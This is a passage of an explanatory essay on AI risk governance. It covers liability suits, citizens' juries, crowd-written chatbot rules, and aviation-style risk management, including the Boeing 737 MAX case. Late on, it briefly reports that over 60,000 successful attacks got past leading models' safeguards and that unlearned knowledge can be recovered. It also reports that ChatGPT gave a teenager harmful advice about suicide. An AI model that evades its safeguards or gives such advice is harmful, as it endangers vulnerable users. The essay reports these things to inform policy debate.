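Under liability, the depot manager would sue Selecta or Northfield after the harm. If she won, she would receive money, which Article 9 of the AI Act does not offer her, and she would have made the company answer to her in public. Kaminski argues that this respects people's dignity and can make rules seem more legitimate to the people who live under them.

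Lawsuits can also produce information that no risk assessor has. In July 2025 the judge in Derek Mobley's case ordered Workday to identify the customers that had turned on certain AI features. A court can thus find out what happened across many employers, each of which sees only its own rejected applicants. Lawmakers can also learn from the cases. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Douglas Kysar's suggestion that modern safety regulation may owe much of its sophistication to earlier litigation.

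Risk regulation sometimes cuts off this source of learning. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that a patient whose balloon catheter had burst during a heart procedure could not sue the manufacturer under state law for a defective design, because the FDA had approved the device in advance. A legislature that licenses AI systems and wants people to be able to sue would be wise to say so explicitly.

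The EU has recently made some claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving this and can show it is likely. But the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so the depot manager would still need to rely on discrimination law.

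Diffuse harms are harder for courts to deal with. When a local newspaper closes after years of lost advertising, no single chatbot company caused the closure, and rents and social media also contributed. Courts have occasionally found a way around such problems. In 1980 California's Supreme Court heard a case about women who had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug called DES while pregnant. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. That worked because every company had made the same drug and its link to the cancer was well established, but neither condition holds for the newspaper.

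Liability also deters too little when losses are very large, because nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose an AI developer with assets of €1 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing €10 billion of damage. The expected harm is €100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most €1 billion, so its expected payment is only €10 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend €20 million a year on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would prevent five times that much expected harm. Japanese law made the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit, but the damage from the 2011 accident far exceeded what the company could pay, and the government took control of it the next year.

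The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge companies for catastrophes in advance, by awarding extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. If the developer's flaw would cause twenty small accidents for every disaster, a court could add €500 million, a twentieth of €10 billion, to the damages for each small one. At that ratio, a small accident would have a 20% chance each year, so the developer's expected annual payment would rise by €100 million, enough to justify the precaution. But judges would have to estimate the ratio with no better data than the forecasters of extinction have. And if the first accident were the disaster, the extra damages would come too late.

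### Letting the public choose

A government could also let people outside the company decide which harms to consider and what limits to set. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that many standards urge organisations to involve the people an AI system affects, but that systematic methods for doing so remain limited or little used.

In one of the better-documented attempts, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and health researchers in Manchester convened two citizens' juries in 2019, in Coventry and Manchester. Each had 18 members, chosen to reflect the wider population, who met for five days and questioned expert witnesses. The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation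 scheme. For each use they chose among three systems. The most accurate could not provide explanations for its decisions, and the least accurate provided the best ones.

The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in the stroke and kidney cases, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the cases involving job applicants and offenders. They reasoned that a rejected applicant could learn from an explanation and do better next time, and that explanations would help people find and correct bias. In their 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, the regulator and the Alan Turing Institute advised organisations to fit the explanation to the setting, in line with what the jurors had said.

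The juries show that ordinary people can make a technical trade-off and give sensible reasons for it, which addresses the complaint that experts make political choices in private. But the juries' effect was modest. The guidance was not binding and set no limit on bias or error. The organisers also chose the four uses and the three systems, so the jurors could not recommend a lottery or reject all three systems.

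In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the most widely supported rules. It was about as capable as a model trained on the company's own rules, and less biased on a standard test. The next year Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the rules for Claude 3.

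The organisers kept only statements that had support in both of the main opinion groups. This excluded proposals about whether a chatbot should put the common good before individual liberty, because the groups disagreed. The method is reasonable for writing rules that most people can accept, but it is a poor way to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, because people disagree about that too and somebody still has to choose a number.

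### A poor imitation of risk management?

Some specialists think the critics are wrong to blame risk management itself. In their view, AI companies have borrowed its vocabulary from aviation and nuclear power but left out the parts that protect people. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that airlines worldwide had one death for every 350,000 passengers who boarded between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, which made flying about forty times safer. Some of this improvement came from better engines and radar, and some from the long-standing practice of investigating every crash and changing the rules afterwards.

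Ziosi and colleagues compare the practice of frontier AI developers with established standards at each stage of the procedure. The first difference is in the risk threshold. The American aviation regulator sets a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. AI companies usually set a capability threshold instead, promising to add safeguards once a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. But the same capability is far more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one available to a few vetted laboratories.

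Some developers compare a new model with those already available and accept it if it adds little "marginal risk". Even if each comparison is accurate, the total risk can keep growing. If every new model is allowed to be 20% riskier than the last, the tenth release after the original could be about six times as risky as the original (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). A fixed limit, like those used in aviation, would reveal the increase. Companies also often omit the safety margin that engineers add in case their estimates are wrong, although the EU's code of practice requires one.

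Older industries also search for hazards more systematically. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team takes each part of a process and asks what would happen if there were "no", "more" or "less" of something. If Selecta's assessors applied "more" to the number of employers using the program, they would soon see that an applicant it wrongly rejects will be rejected by all of them, a harm missing from their register. They might also apply "no" to human review and ask what happens when busy recruiters stop reading the applications at the bottom of the list.

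If fully accepted, this diagnosis turns many criticisms of risk management into arguments for doing more of it. If companies choose their own limits, regulators can set them instead. If assessors overlook harms, they can use methods designed to find them. If a company always repairs its product but never withdraws it, an authority can order its withdrawal, as aviation authorities ground aircraft. SaferAI's low scores for companies' safety frameworks would then measure how much of the procedure the companies had yet to adopt.

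### What better practice could fix

The survey by Ziosi and colleagues supports this diagnosis only in part. It lists 39 open problems, classifies all but one by type, and proposes no solutions.

| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts broadly agree on what to do, but organisations do it badly or not at all | 12 | Companies apply risk thresholds inconsistently |
| Frontier AI does not fit established methods | 18 | Nobody knows how to combine risks that have no common measure |
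| Experts do not agree on the science | 8 | Developers cannot reliably remove dangerous knowledge for good |

The remaining problem is how to anticipate harms that emerge only after other companies have built a model into their products.

The 12 failures of implementation are the best candidates for reform. Organisations could list foreseeable misuse, assess models they use only internally, and define which incidents they must report and what has to happen next. They could also stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Proposals for independent auditing include a common fund, a regulator that assigns auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. None of this requires a scientific discovery, but companies or legislators would have to accept the cost.

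The other types are harder. These numbers are only a rough guide, because some problems matter much more than others and, according to the survey, a short list may mean researchers have neglected a subject. Still, fewer than a third of the problems come from failing to do what other industries already know how to do.

Combining risks is one method that transfers badly to AI. Established practice sometimes lets a company accept a new risk if it reduces another by at least as much. This makes sense when both risks are ways an engine can fail. Applied to AI, it would let a developer offset discrimination against job applicants with better protection against cyber-attacks, and the applicants would have good reason to object. Experts also disagree about whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

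Safeguards in other industries, such as the concrete wall around a reactor, also last longer than those in AI. People keep finding ways around the protections in AI models, and one public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven leading companies. Methods that make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge hide it from most users, but a determined attacker can often recover it.

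Some harms also develop over months. Before a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, ChatGPT had given the teenager harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate conversations. A tester who examined those replies one by one could have missed much of what was wrong.

Ziosi and colleagues are also cautious about safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to justify deploying a system. A safety case cannot rule out a risk that its authors have not thought of. When a technology changes quickly, a safety case may also make people overconfident.

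Aviation itself shows the risk of letting a manufacturer assess the safety of its own product. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing assumed in its assessment that pilots would react within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten and described the result as catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, and congressional investigators later found that Boeing had not told the agency about that test. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

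Regulators then grounded the aircraft while Boeing changed the software. The US grounding lasted twenty months. Regulators could do this because they had legal authority over the design and investigators could trace both crashes to the same fault. An aircraft design also stays in service for decades, so the lessons of an accident remain useful, whereas a frontier AI model may be obsolete within a year.
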